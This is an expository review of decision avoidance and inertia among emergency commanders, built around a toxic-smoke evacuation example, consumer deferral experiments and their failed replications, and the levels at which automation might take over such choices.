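# Decision avoidance under time pressure and the delegation of critical choices to automation

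## What is decision avoidance, and what does it mean to delegate a choice to a machine?

Decision avoidance is postponing a choice, failing to act, or accepting the current state of things in order not to choose. Psychologists have studied it in shoppers, students and investors, and more recently in the people who command police, fire and ambulance crews. One argument for letting automated systems act on their own is that people hesitate in emergencies, when avoiding a decision can be fatal. But evidence that people hesitate does not show that a machine would do better, because a machine can act instantly and still be wrong.

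In *Decision inertia* (2015), Alison, Power and colleagues describe a training exercise for emergency services in the United Kingdom. In the scenario, two aircraft have crashed over a city, one into a residential tower and the other into a power station. The smoke might be toxic, and a commander must decide whether to evacuate the people in its path.

*Evacuation/Sheltering*, guidance from the US disaster agency FEMA, bases the choice on whether staying indoors will protect people well enough and whether there is time to get them out before the plume arrives. The answers depend on the chemical, the wind, the roads and how airtight the buildings are, and the commander will know few of these things early on.

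Sheltering indoors and evacuating both carry risks. Stewart-Evans (2020), in *Chemical Hazards and Poisons Report*, a review for Public Health England, explains that a closed building slows the exchange of air, so the concentration of the chemical stays lower indoors than outdoors. This protection fades with time. Once the plume has passed, the air inside is worse than the air outside, and people need to open the windows again. If people evacuate, the cloud may catch them on foot or in their cars.

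Sheltering is therefore an action that a commander must decide to take, because someone has to tell residents to shut the windows and turn off the fans before the smoke arrives. A commander who gives no order leaves people at home with the windows open.

The decision window is the time between the first sign of danger and the last moment when acting still helps. In a hypothetical emergency, smoke will reach a housing estate 40 minutes after the first report, and warning and moving the residents takes 25 minutes. The window for evacuation closes at minute 15, when the smoke is still some way off. If sealing the buildings takes five minutes, the window for sheltering stays open until minute 35. So one emergency can have several windows, and the commander can lose an option well before anything looks urgent.

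### Four forms of avoidance

Christopher Anderson's review *The psychology of doing nothing* (2003) grouped research from several disciplines under four effects. Any of them could affect the plume commander, and an onlooker would find them hard to tell apart because in each case no evacuation order goes out.

Choice deferral is declining to pick any option for now, either to wait or to look for other options. The commander defers by asking for another air reading or asking whether there is a third plan. Berens and Funke (2020), in *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral as two forms*, point out that this category combines postponing a decision with rejecting every option, which can itself be a good decision. They also distinguish avoiding a choice from avoiding the action that should follow it. A commander who has decided to evacuate but hasn't picked up the radio is avoiding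 the action, not the choice.

Status quo bias is a preference for the existing state of affairs because it is the existing one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, observe that most real decisions include the option of doing nothing or keeping to a current or previous decision. If the commander set a 200-metre cordon at minute two, it may still be 200 metres at minute twelve only because the tape is already up. Habit can also set the status quo. According to Stewart-Evans, British and European services have tended to favour sheltering, while American responders have more commonly evacuated, so whether sheltering or evacuation feels like "no change" may depend on the country.

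Omission bias is judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. An evacuation puts frail people on the road, where one of them may die. If the commander gives that death more weight than a death from smoke in a flat she never cleared, she will lean towards leaving everyone where they are. The classic example is a parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child when both the flu and the vaccine carry some risk of death. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, note that researchers also use the term more loosely, for any preference for inaction when something might go wrong.

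*The consequences of doing nothing* (Tykocinski and Pittman, 1998) describes inaction inertia, in which people who have passed up an attractive opportunity then decline a less attractive one of the same kind, even though it is still worth taking. Suppose a commander could have ordered an evacuation at minute five, when the roads were empty, but did not. By minute twelve the roads are filling up, and an evacuation would help fewer people, though still some. The commander decides against it because the better chance has gone. Emergencies seem likely to produce inaction inertia because the options so often get worse with time.

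Anderson explains all four with his rational-emotional model, whose main components are costs and benefits, anticipated regret, and difficulty of selection. Costs and benefits are the straightforward component, since waiting is sometimes the better option. Difficulty of selection means trouble telling which option is better, as when choosing between leaky old flats and a jammed road.

*The Psychology of Doing Nothing*, a Gresham College lecture, describes regret as comparing what is with what might have been. A person who anticipates regret makes that comparison in advance and tends to avoid the decision that might cause it. For example, the plume commander imagines the public inquiry before anyone has been hurt.

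Feldman and colleagues use norm theory to explain why people expect to regret acting more than not acting. According to the theory, bad outcomes feel worse when they follow unusual behaviour, because it is easy to imagine having done the usual thing. Inaction is often the usual thing, but a fire commander's role is to act, so she could regret inaction more. An effect found in parents or investors therefore may not carry over unchanged to people whose job is to intervene.

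### Deliberating too long, and freezing

Decision inertia occurs when a person keeps deliberating, and so does not act, although no useful new information is coming. Alison and colleagues introduced the concept as a contrast to Anderson's avoidance, which they regard as passive because the person chooses not to decide for the time being. A commander experiencing inertia is still actively considering whether to commit, refuse or defer, and the deliberation uses up the time available.

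Power and Alison, in *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences* (2017), add that commanders can't simply defer, because their job is to take control. They go back and forth between the consequences of acting too soon, without enough information, and those of acting too late. They typically face a least-worst choice, in which they expect every option, including doing nothing, to cause harm.

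The line between inertia and avoidance is not very clear. Berens and Funke count research on inertia as part of the wider study of decision avoidance, and Alison and colleagues link inertia to Anderson's "doing nothing". The distinction still seems worth keeping because the remedies may differ. Someone who is dodging a choice might need a deadline or a person to insist, while someone who wants to act but can't stop weighing consequences might need a clear goal or a rule for when to stop. The definition of inertia is also awkward to apply during an event, because it is much easier to see afterward that no useful information was coming.

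Freezing, by contrast, is a bodily response to threat in which movement and action stop, briefly or for longer. *Freeze for action* (2017) describes it in animals as a state of attentive immobility that appears at intermediate levels of danger, slows the heart and sharpens perception. *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses* (2026) explains that researchers look for freezing in people by measuring heart rate and body sway on a pressure-sensitive platform.

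That sort of freezing differs from tonic immobility, a later and much deeper shutdown of movement that can occur when danger is close and inescapable. *Acting upon threat* (2026) notes that scientists have used "freezing" inconsistently for both. People also say a commander "froze" when she was sitting in a control room miles from the fire, thinking. The bodily sense of the word fits firefighters and residents near the smoke far better than it fits her.

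### When waiting is sensible

Waiting is reasonable when it brings information that could change the choice and leaves enough time to use it. A workable test is to count delay as a failure when its expected harm exceeds the value of what the decision-maker learns by waiting.

An invented example shows how the test works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the smoke is toxic. Evacuating causes 2 units of harm, through accidents and the strain on frail people, whether or not the smoke is toxic. Leaving people in place causes 10 units if the smoke is toxic and none if it isn't. The expected harm is therefore 2 units for evacuating now and 3 units (30% of 10) for leaving people in place. With no further information, the commander should evacuate.

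Now suppose a reliable test of the smoke is on its way. If the result came at once, she would evacuate only when the smoke was toxic, and expected harm would fall to 0.6 (30% of 2). The information is worth the difference, 1.4 units. What matters next is what the wait costs:

- **The result arrives inside the window.** Starting late makes the evacuation a little worse, adding, say, 1 unit of harm if the smoke is toxic. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3, well under 1.4, so she should wait.
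- **The result arrives after the window has closed.** If the smoke is toxic, she can no longer evacuate and the harm is 10 where it could have been 2. The expected cost of waiting is 2.4 (30% of 8), which is more than 1.4. She should have gone without the result.

The test result is equally accurate in both cases but arrives at different times. Berens and Funke make the same point more generally, arguing that the closer a deadline gets, the more likely deferring is to do more harm than good. Information that would lead to the same order either way has no value under this criterion. Because the criterion uses expected outcomes, we judge the commander on what she could have known at the time. She may still have been right to evacuate even if the smoke turns out to be harmless.

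A real commander has to guess the 30%, the harms and when the window will close, which is harder than doing the arithmetic. Two sensible people could guess differently enough to reach opposite answers.

### What a machine can take over

Delegation means giving another person or a machine the authority to choose, in advance or in the moment. Commanders already delegate to deputies. Delegating to a machine also raises the question of which part of the job to hand over.

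*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For the plume, sensors might collect all the readings and software might forecast the smoke's path, while the commander alone decides whether to evacuate.

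The model uses a ten-level scale for selecting and acting. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At successively higher levels, it suggests a single option, carries that option out if a person approves, or carries it out unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. At the highest level, it decides everything and ignores the person.

Five arrangements cover most of what matters in an emergency. The quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens when the commander does nothing.

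| Arrangement | What the machine does about the plume | If the commander stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sounds an alarm when readings rise | No order goes out |
| Advising | Recommends evacuation | No order goes out |
| Acting unless vetoed | Announces an evacuation and starts a countdown | The order goes out when the countdown ends |
| Acting if nobody responds | Waits until a set minute, then orders the evacuation | The order goes out at that minute |
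| Acting without asking | Orders the evacuation as soon as readings meet its criteria | The order has already gone out |

Decision automation means that a machine selects and carries out an action, rather than just warning or advising, so it covers the last three rows. A warning can get a commander thinking sooner, but if she then stalls, the response is delayed too.

Fallback automation, shown in the fourth row, is a machine that acts only if no person has responded by a set time. It is easy to confuse with a veto, because silence produces the same result under both. They differ when the commander is awake but undecided. Under fallback automation, any answer from her, including "everyone stays put", ends the machine's role, whereas under a veto the machine has already made a choice and she has to overturn it. If people do favour whatever is already under way, a veto could make them less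 likely to intervene, so their avoidance would help to carry out the machine's choice.

When a choice is delegated in advance, a person still has to make it, but earlier. Someone must set the criteria, probably months before the fire and under little time pressure, and that person can get them wrong or keep putting the job off.

The kind of machine matters as much as its authority. A fixed-rule device does one thing when one condition holds. For example, a gas detector might shut a building's air intakes when the gas rises above a set concentration. Engineers chose that threshold, anyone can inspect it, and the detector responds to nothing else. An AI model can use wind forecasts, traffic and the text of emergency calls to produce a recommendation for a combination of facts that no engineer considered. This flexibility makes the model useful, but it also makes its behaviour in a new emergency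 harder to predict.

FEMA states that no simple technical method exists for choosing between evacuation and shelter, because the weight of each factor changes from one release to the next. If that is right, a fixed rule can close the air intakes but can't sensibly make the whole choice, and a good record for gas detectors would be weak evidence about how well an AI model would make it. The more sophisticated system also doesn't necessarily have more authority, since the AI model might only advise while the simple detector acts without anyone's approval.

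Either sort of machine can fail to act on a real danger, which is a miss, or act when there is none, which is a false alarm. Lowering the gas detector's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The people relying on a machine can add an error called automation bias, which is following the machine's output instead of checking it, even when it is wrong. This bias can blur the distinctions between the rows of the table. If a commander reads "shelter" on a screen and passes it on without looking at the wind, the commander is formally only taking advice, but in practice the machine has made the decision.

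## Does time pressure make people choose, or stall?

People put off choices even when nobody is hurrying them. *Decision Conflict and Deferral in A Class of Logit Models* (2020) gives examples of employees who don't sign up for any available pension plan and patients who delay choosing between recommended treatments, often harming their health. Emergencies come with deadlines. If a deadline makes people stall rather than choose, their hesitation is a stronger reason to hand the choice to a machine, although the machine would still have to choose well.

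Psychologists have mostly studied this question with shopping decisions. They found that time pressure reduces deferral for some choices but not others. Some of the older findings this work builds on have not held up well in larger studies.

### Deferral without a deadline

In the simplest economic theory of choice, a person gives each option a value and picks the highest. Waiting is one of the options, so people should wait only if waiting is worth more than the best alternative. Adding a second good option therefore can't make them more likely to wait, unless they learn from it what else might be available. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, predicted that a second option could make people more likely to wait even without such information. They proposed that people look for a reason to prefer one option, and that a reason is hard to find when two options have different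 strengths.

*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes the best-known test. Three groups of students imagined passing a shop that was holding a one-day clearance sale of CD players, with a popular Sony for $99, well below the list price. In the group offered only the Sony, 34% said they would wait and learn more about the various models. When the shop also had a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, another bargain, 46% said they would wait. When the other player was an inferior Aiwa at its full price of $105, only 24% said they would.

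In other experiments in the series, students choosing between two gambles or two apartments could ask for another option at some cost. On average, 64% did so when each option had its own advantage, compared with 40% when one was plainly better. In an experiment with real rewards, students had earned $1.50 and could swap it for a metal pen, which 75% did. When they could also choose a pair of plastic pens, only 47% swapped the money for either.

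In one experiment, students imagined that they had just sat a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, but the offer would soon expire. Of those told they had passed, 54% would buy the holiday, as would 57% of those told they had failed. Of those told that the results would come out the day after the offer expired, only 32% would buy it straight away, and 61% would pay $5 to hold the price until they had their result. Because these were different groups of students, we can't tell which individuals would have made the same choice whatever their result. Still, many were apparently willing to pay for news that wouldn't change their plans. A commander who delays an order to wait for a smoke reading that won't change it is doing something similar.

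Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, gave a slightly different explanation, that people defer because the options are close in overall appeal, however many trade-offs they involve. In the first of seven studies, 190 students made imaginary purchases of speakers, answering machines, laptops and electric shavers. Adding a second, equally attractive product raised the share who bought nothing by 11 percentage points on average, and it made no significant difference whether the two products differed on two features or four. Adding a clearly worse product cut that share by 14 points. A second study found a similar rise (12 points) and fall (19 points) among 300 students who had looked over the full range of products beforehand, so they could learn nothing new about the market from the pair they were offered.

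Dhar then had 30 students think aloud. When two options were close, students who deferred voiced almost equal numbers of thoughts favouring each (2.6 and 2.4 on average), while those who chose voiced 2.6 favouring their choice and 1.4 favouring the alternative. In a fourth study, some students rated every feature of both products before deciding, and deferral rose by 17 points because the exercise made the products look more alike. This casts some doubt on the usual advice that hesitant people should go through their options thoroughly. Closeness mattered less to students who had first practised putting a money value on the trade-offs.

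For about thirty years this was the standard account of why people defer. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) re-examined the published data and ran 40 replications, with 26,703 participants in total. They re-tested the comparisons of two conflicting options with a single option and with a pair that had an obvious winner, as well as Luce's 1998 finding that harder trade-offs lead to more deferral. The results cast doubt on all of this earlier work. Some of that doubt comes from within the original research group, since Simonson co-wrote the 1993 review.

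The re-examination showed that experimenters can't reliably make people hesitate by adding a second CD player, which leaves a textbook finding open to question. Conflict may still make people hesitate in some cases, but Evangelidis and colleagues conclude that finding a robust link will take more research. If the effect exists in choices like these, it is probably small or depends on details that nobody has identified. The claim that commanders stall because their options conflict would need evidence from studies of commanders.

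### Important decisions

There is better support for the simpler explanation that people put off decisions because the decisions matter. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) reports seven online experiments with between 200 and 607 Americans in each. In each experiment, the options stayed the same while the importance of the choice varied.

| Experiment | More important and less important version | What waiting involved | Deferred (more important) | Deferred (less important) |
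|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pension plan affecting 80% or 3% of retirement income | Time to look for other plans | 87% | 69% |
| 2 | The same, with freedom to switch plans at any time | No extra flexibility | 79% | 65% |
| 3 | Laptop with no returns, or with a six-month trial | The laptops might be gone later | 33% | 21% |
| 4 | Training course with a huge effect on a career, or almost none | No new information; half would lose a $20 discount | 25% | 13% |
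| 5 | Apartment for two years or two months | Time to learn about others | 66% | 49% |
| 6 | The same, with a dearer second apartment | Time to learn about others | 69% | 54% |
| 7 | The same, with one apartment clearly better | Time to learn about others | 46% | 40% |

The seventh difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so importance seems to matter less when the answer is obvious. In the fourth experiment, the most telling, participants knew that there were no other courses and no more information to find, yet a quarter of those facing the important choice preferred to decide next month. Losing the discount did not measurably change this preference. Krijnen and colleagues suggest that people follow an often sensible rule of thumb that important decisions deserve time, and apply it even when more time doesn't help.

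In the fifth and sixth experiments, participants who saw two apartments with different advantages deferred less often than those who saw one. The rates were 47% versus 68% in the fifth experiment and 55% versus 67% in the sixth. This was also an early sign of a problem with the older account, which predicts that the conflict between two such apartments should increase deferral.

Krijnen and colleagues asked 100 people what would happen if an employer explained to staff how important it is to save for retirement. Three quarters thought that more of the staff would join the pension plan, and nobody thought that fewer would. The experiments suggest instead that stressing the stakes can backfire, and that it may work better to stress that a decision is reversible. By the same logic, a commander might commit sooner to an order that she can take back. However, none of the participants in these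 studies were in command, and they risked losing at most a laptop or $20 by waiting. The experiments also listed "decide later" as an answer, which may have made people more likely to choose it.

### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

People can also do nothing because acting feels worse. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people about vaccinating an imaginary child when the vaccine itself could kill. Participants were reluctant even when the vaccine was much less likely to kill the child than the disease was. A teaching page titled *Omission bias* gives a simple version of the problem, in which a flu has a 10% chance of killing you and its vaccine has a 5% chance, so refusing the vaccine doubles your risk of death.

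Ritov and Baron found that participants were even more reluctant when told that the danger fell on a particular risk group, although the overall chance of death was the same and no test was available to show who belonged to the group. People seem to become less willing to act when they know they are missing a decisive fact. A commander who sees smoke but doesn't know what is in it is in much the same position.

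*Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2003) questions whether the evidence from vaccination studies shows either an omission or a bias. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) summarises critics' objections that vaccination is an unusually loaded subject, and that many of the studies had people weigh one probability against another when a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would have been a better measure.

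Jamison and colleagues therefore repeated a simpler experiment, published by Spranca, Minsk and Baron in 1991. In one of its stories, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. Each of the 313 participants read only one version, so they couldn't compare the two and adjust their answers. Those who read about the recommendation judged it more immoral than the others judged the silence, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and held the player more responsible, by 0.40 to 0.53. Psychologists usually call differences of that size small to medium.

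This part of omission bias replicates, but it concerns how people judge a man who wants his opponent to fall ill. That differs considerably from how a commander who is trying to save people decides what to do. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was weaker for decisions, which are what matter in an emergency, than for judgments of morality and blame. Researchers have since looked for the same bias in language models.

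Regret explains inaction less well than psychologists once assumed. Participants in the 2020 replication attributed somewhat more regret to inaction than to harmful action. In seven studies from 2024, Evangelidis and Gunadi asked people how others would feel about the same outcome after acting and after not acting. When the question made it easy to answer that the two would feel the same, most people no longer said that action brings stronger feelings. A commander may well dread the inquiry, but these experiments don't establish that she dreads it more if she acts than if she doesn't.

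### What time pressure changes

In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis (1999) report five studies of consumer choices. They found that time pressure made people defer less when the options were in strong conflict, but did not reduce deferral when there was little conflict.

Dhar and Nowlis explain this by separating a shopper's decision about which option is better from her decision about whether to take it. With plenty of time, she might consider every feature and let a laptop's long battery life make up for its extra weight. In a hurry, she is more likely to use a noncompensatory rule, such as "take the lightest", in which a strength in one respect can't make up for a weakness in another. She can then pick out the best option almost at once, without the conflict that would have held her up.

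Time pressure also changes how she answers the second question. She pays less attention to features the options share and relies more on those that differ. Suppose two apartments are equally cheap and close to work, but one is noisy and the other is damp. If she is in a hurry, she will notice mainly the noise and the damp, neither of which is a reason to sign a lease. If the apartments instead share their faults, but one has a balcony and the other has a garden, she will notice mainly the balcony and the garden, which are both reasons to sign.

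Consistent with this pattern, time pressure did not reduce deferral when the options differed in their bad features. This is probably the most important finding in the consumer literature for emergencies, because a commander's options tend to differ in the same way. Evacuating and sheltering have the same purpose but differ in who gets hurt and how. Evacuating risks accidents and strain, while sheltering risks smoke seeping into flats. If the shopping result carries over, a deadline would do much less to make people choose between two harmful options than between two attractive ones.

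Dhar and Nowlis found that time pressure reduced deferral in high-conflict choices, but this may not hold in emergencies. Having to choose a consumer product quickly is mild pressure compared with a fire, and a shopper who declines to buy usually loses little. The finding also depends on conflict making people defer more, an effect that Evangelidis and colleagues had trouble reproducing. Their replications tested conflict, not time pressure, so they don't refute Dhar and Nowlis. But if conflict doesn't reliably raise deferral, a deadline has little extra deferral to reduce.

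### A race against a time limit

Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*, offer a model that helps to explain how pressure could work in either direction. It builds on sequential sampling models, in which a person makes up her mind by gathering support for the options bit by bit. The decision runs as follows:

1. Each option has some amount of each relevant attribute. An action film might score 10 for excitement and 0 for information, and a documentary the reverse.
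2. As the person thinks about these attributes, support for each option builds up over time.
3. If the support for one option reaches a threshold, she chooses it.
4. If no option has reached the threshold by a time limit, she defers.

The full model includes random variation, so the same person can choose on one occasion and defer on another. A simpler version leaves out this variation and assumes that the better option's lead over its rival builds up at a steady rate. The time a person needs to choose is then the threshold divided by that rate. She chooses if that time is within the limit and defers if it isn't.

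A commander whose preferred option gains 0.5 units of support a second, and who wants 10 units before she commits, would need 20 seconds to choose. She would choose within a 25-second limit. If the limit were 15 seconds and nothing else changed, she would defer, so in this case time pressure would cause the stalling. But people in a hurry may settle for less support. If she lowered her threshold to 6 units, she would choose after 12 seconds, within the shorter limit.

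| Rate (units per second) | Threshold | Time needed | Result with a 15-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 seconds | Defers |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 seconds | Chooses |
| 0.2 | 6 | 30 seconds | Defers |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 seconds | Chooses |

In the third row the options are closer together, so the lead grows at only 0.2 units a second. A threshold of 6 is now too high, and she would have to lower it to 3 to decide in time. In the last row she has switched to a simpler rule of the kind Dhar and Nowlis describe, and looks at only one feature. The lead grows twice as fast as before, so she can keep her original threshold.

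The effect of time pressure therefore depends on what else changes with it. If the time limit and the threshold both fall by half, the result stays the same. The commander is more likely to stall if the limit falls by more than the threshold, and more likely to choose if the threshold falls by more. A simpler rule helps only when one feature clearly separates the options. This follows from the arithmetic, but someone would have to measure how far real commanders lower their thresholds.

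The simplified version also leaves out the errors that hurrying causes. It has no random variation, so the better option always wins, however low the threshold. When support for the options varies randomly, the worse one can cross a low threshold by chance before the better one catches up. A person who meets the deadline by requiring less support will therefore make more mistakes.

Bhatia and Mullett show that the model reproduces eight published findings about deferral. This looked more impressive in 2016 than it does now, because replications have since cast doubt on two of the findings, and reproducing those two lends the model little support. The first is that people defer less when one option beats the other on every attribute, which the 2023 replications called into question. The second, from a 2003 paper by Dhar and Simonson, is that letting people defer draws them away from middling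 options in particular. Evangelidis reports in a forthcoming commentary that nine preregistered replications of that paper supported only some of its hypotheses, and that the chance to defer did not systematically take choices from particular options.

The better evidence comes from decision times. If people defer when time runs out, they should tend to defer the same choices that they make slowly when deferring isn't an option. Bhatia and Mullett had the same participants make choices with and without the option to defer, and found the link between decision time and deferral that the model predicts.

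*Decide To Defer*, a conference poster (Su, 2023), complicates this picture because the strongest predictor of deferral in its experiment was the low average value of the options. People deferred mostly when none of the options was much good, and those willing to defer did so faster for poor sets of options than for good ones. That looks more like rejecting the options than running out of time. Of the participants, 28 deferred on fewer than about a fifth of the choices, while 17 deferred more often. The study was small, but it raises the possibility that in emergencies, where every option may be bad, some people might refuse to choose while most of the decision window is still open, and more time would not help them.

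### From shops to emergencies

In these experiments on choosing apartments and laptops, researchers can easily vary the deadline or the stakes, so they can tell whether either one caused a change in behaviour. Interviews with commanders after real fires can't establish this, because nobody can run the same fire twice, once with ten minutes to decide and once with thirty, or randomly assign commanders to fires where the options differ in their harms.

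But deferring means something different in the laboratory. In the usual task, as Bhatia and Mullett describe it, participants defer by giving an answer, such as saying that they can't decide or want to search for more information, so they still finish on time. A commander usually defers by saying nothing, while the smoke keeps moving and her options disappear. Some of the experiments did include a sale that was about to end or a laptop that might sell out, but the losses were imaginary and small. A deadline for answering a question may not affect people the way a closing decision window does.

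Commanders also differ from the participants, who were mostly students and online volunteers. Training might protect them, as practice with trade-offs did for the students in Dhar's study. But Shafir and colleagues mention that expert physicians, deciding about hypothetical patients, also became more likely to keep to the default when they had an additional good alternative. That finding comes from the line of research that the later replications put in doubt, so it can't settle whether expertise helps. More relevant evidence comes from a disaster exercise in which trained teams missed deadlines, which shows that a deadline alone doesn't guarantee a decision, even among professionals.

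The deferral rates are the least transferable findings from these experiments, because they depend on the products, on how the researchers put the question and on the fact that participants lost little or nothing by waiting. Someone designing a machine that steps in when a commander fails to respond would have to measure how often that happens in exercises where waiting closes off options. The designer would also have to record how often the commanders who did decide in time chose badly.

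## Why do trained commanders stall when every option is bad?

Some emergency commanders stall even though they have a duty to act, years of training and a clear idea of the harm delay can do. The psychologists who have studied them most closely think they stall while trying hard to decide. Interviews, a large training exercise and a few experiments offer some support for this view. This evidence shows a good deal about commanders' worries, but much less about how often they stall and almost nothing about whether those who stalled would have chosen well if they had hurried.

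### How the idea developed

Laurence Alison and his colleagues in Liverpool spent more than 15 years studying critical incidents, rare, high-stakes events that demand more resources than the responders have. They noticed that even experienced people often took no action when the answer was unclear, as if doing nothing were the safest option. Alison and colleagues were already using the term "decision inertia" in a 2008 book chapter on how organisations affect such decisions. Power's doctoral thesis, *Cognition in crisis* (2015), traces the concept to criticism of how real emergencies were handled, which was mostly about failures to act and less often about poor decisions.

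Criticism after the event is a reasonable place to start studying why commanders stall, but it gives a skewed sample. Inquiries examine emergencies that went badly, and hindsight then makes it easy to see that somebody should have acted sooner. They rarely examine cases in which a commander waited and turned out to be right.

Power and Alison (2019), in *Decision inertia in critical incidents*, describe inertia as a loop. For the commander facing the smoke plume, one round might go like this:

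1. She assesses the situation. Smoke is drifting towards a housing estate and may be toxic.
2. She generates options. She could evacuate the residents or tell them to shelter.
3. She evaluates the options. An evacuation might kill frail people on the road, and sheltering might leave families breathing smoke in leaky flats.
4. She can't accept either result, so she goes back to the first step to check whether she has misread the situation.

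Careful people repeat this loop all the time, which is useful while new information is coming in. Power and Alison call it redundant when it continues, with nothing useful left to learn, until the chance to act has gone. Suppose each round takes four minutes and evacuation is possible only until minute 15. The commander can complete three rounds in time, but the fourth ends at minute 16, so she loses the chance to evacuate without ever having decided against it.

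Power and Alison also say that commanders know very well what will happen if they fail to decide. Knowing this doesn't necessarily help them decide, because it gives them more bad outcomes to think about.

Alison and colleagues argue that failing to act is often the worst result, because a team can notice and revise a poor decision but drifts if it makes none. This argument only works if the decision is reversible. *Choice and Consequence* (Shortland, Alison and colleagues, 2020), which drew on interviews with members of the US armed forces, concludes that many of the options in a critical incident are irreversible. A commander can widen a cordon and narrow it again, but she can't easily get several hundred evacuees back indoors once the plume has reached the road. The advice that any decision is better than none is therefore good for decisions like setting a cordon, but doubtful for the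 choices on which commanders seem most likely to stall.

### The simulated air crash

The main observational evidence comes from the British training exercise in which two aircraft crash over a city. It lasted two days and involved 194 people from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services, the military, local government, utilities and transport. All were experienced responders who might have to deal with a real crash. The first day ran from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. and simulated two days of emergency response, and the next morning simulated the start of the recovery.

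The organisers put each agency's team in its own room and the senior "gold" commanders, who set the overall strategy, in another. A control room sent them videos, audio clips and printed messages about the smoke, the casualties, the traffic and hospital generators running out of fuel. The teams communicated through a chat system and labelled each message as seeking information, a decision or an action. Alison and colleagues then coded whether each message concerned the sender's own agency or another one.

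On average, each agency sent 55.6 messages seeking information, 30.0 about decisions and 16.2 about actions. It sent 68.4 messages about its own affairs and 33.0 to or about other agencies. These differences are too large to attribute to chance, but they don't show that anyone stalled. Alison and colleagues accept that a well-run response would also produce more questions than actions, because several answers can inform one decision. They also acknowledge that the teams may have seen the chat system mainly as a place to ask for information. The counts exclude anything people said aloud in their rooms.

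To focus on decisions that mattered, Alison and colleagues asked five outside experts (three senior police officers, a chief fire officer and a former member of the military) to review the timeline. The experts picked out issues that the agencies had to settle together, and at least four experts agreed on six of these issues. The researchers checked each issue for three possible barriers to action: no deadline, more than two agencies involved, and no clear goal from the gold commanders.

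| Issue | Deadline | More than two agencies | Clear goal | Messages within agencies | Messages between agencies | Share between agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating resources | No | Yes | No | 34 | 8 | 19% |
| Sorting casualties | No | Yes | No | 14 | 10 | 42% |
| Failed communication channels | Yes | Yes | No | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Evacuation from the smoke | Yes | Yes | No | 8 | 12 | 60% |
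| Where to put the reception centre | No | No | Yes | 9 | 13 | 59% |
| Handing control to the local authority | No | No | Yes | 4 | 14 | 78% |

On the two issues with all three barriers, most messages stayed within a single agency. The fire service, for example, asked about its own foam reserves. Alison and colleagues concluded that the barriers together had caused inertia, with teams collecting information about themselves when they should have been agreeing on what to do.

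Six issues are very few to support that conclusion. Across them, the correlation between the number of barriers and the number of messages between agencies was -0.54, with a p-value of 0.27. If barriers and messages were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up about 27% of the time. Alison and colleagues report that the result was not significant, suggest that their data set was too small to detect an effect, and say that they can't establish cause.

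The issues that lacked a clear goal were exactly those that involved more than two agencies, so we can't tell whether the teams struggled because nobody had told them what to aim for or because too many agencies were involved. More data from the same kind of exercise might not settle this.

The evidence on deadlines is mixed. The reception centre and the handover of control had no deadline, yet messages about them focused most on action. The evacuation and the failed communication channels did have deadlines, and agencies discussed both with one another, but Alison and colleagues report that the discussion did not lead to action. On the evacuation, the gold commanders asked for updates on the smoke's direction and intensity but set no goal. Among the four issues without a clear goal, the two with a deadline had a larger share of messages between agencies than the two without. This suggests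 deadlines may help, but the comparison has only two issues on each side.

A clear goal looks like the most promising of the three explanations, but the timing weakens it. The gold commanders announced that the local authority would take the lead only at the very end of the response phase. By then the authority had already called a meeting to plan the recovery, as its normal role required, so it may have acted because it knew its job, regardless of what the gold commanders said.

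Alison and colleagues counted messages but did not time decisions. The definition of inertia depends on how late a decision came and whether the information people asked for would have been useless, and we can't determine either from their figures.

### What commanders say they fear

For their 2017 study, Power and Alison interviewed 31 British commanders, 15 from the fire service, 12 from the police and four from the ambulance service. All had at least 15 years' experience, and the average was 24. Each chose a difficult past decision that had serious consequences and would have been very hard to reverse. The incidents included riots, collapsed buildings, hostage-taking, chemical leaks and floods.

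The interviewers used the Critical Decision Method, a technique for studying expertise in which a person goes over the same event several times. Each commander picked an incident, set out its timeline, answered detailed questions about what they had noticed and wanted, and then considered what might have gone differently. The interviews averaged 99 minutes.

Power and Alison found that commanders' goal of saving life, which usually meant going in, could conflict with their goal of preventing harm, which often meant holding back. Sending a crew into an unstable building might rescue the people inside or kill the crew. All three services agreed that saving life came first, and one ambulance commander recited the objectives as "save life and blah blah blah". But agreeing on that priority did not settle how much risk to accept.

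Commanders imagined immediate harms, such as injuries to the public or their own crews, but they feared being blamed long afterwards too. One police commander remembered wondering, "Am I going to be professionally embarrassed by this?" Another said that people could spend years in warm offices picking apart one officer's decision. Commanders also worried about friendships, relations with other services, their organisation's reputation and the overtime bill. One police commander said that worries with little to do with public safety sometimes delayed decisions.

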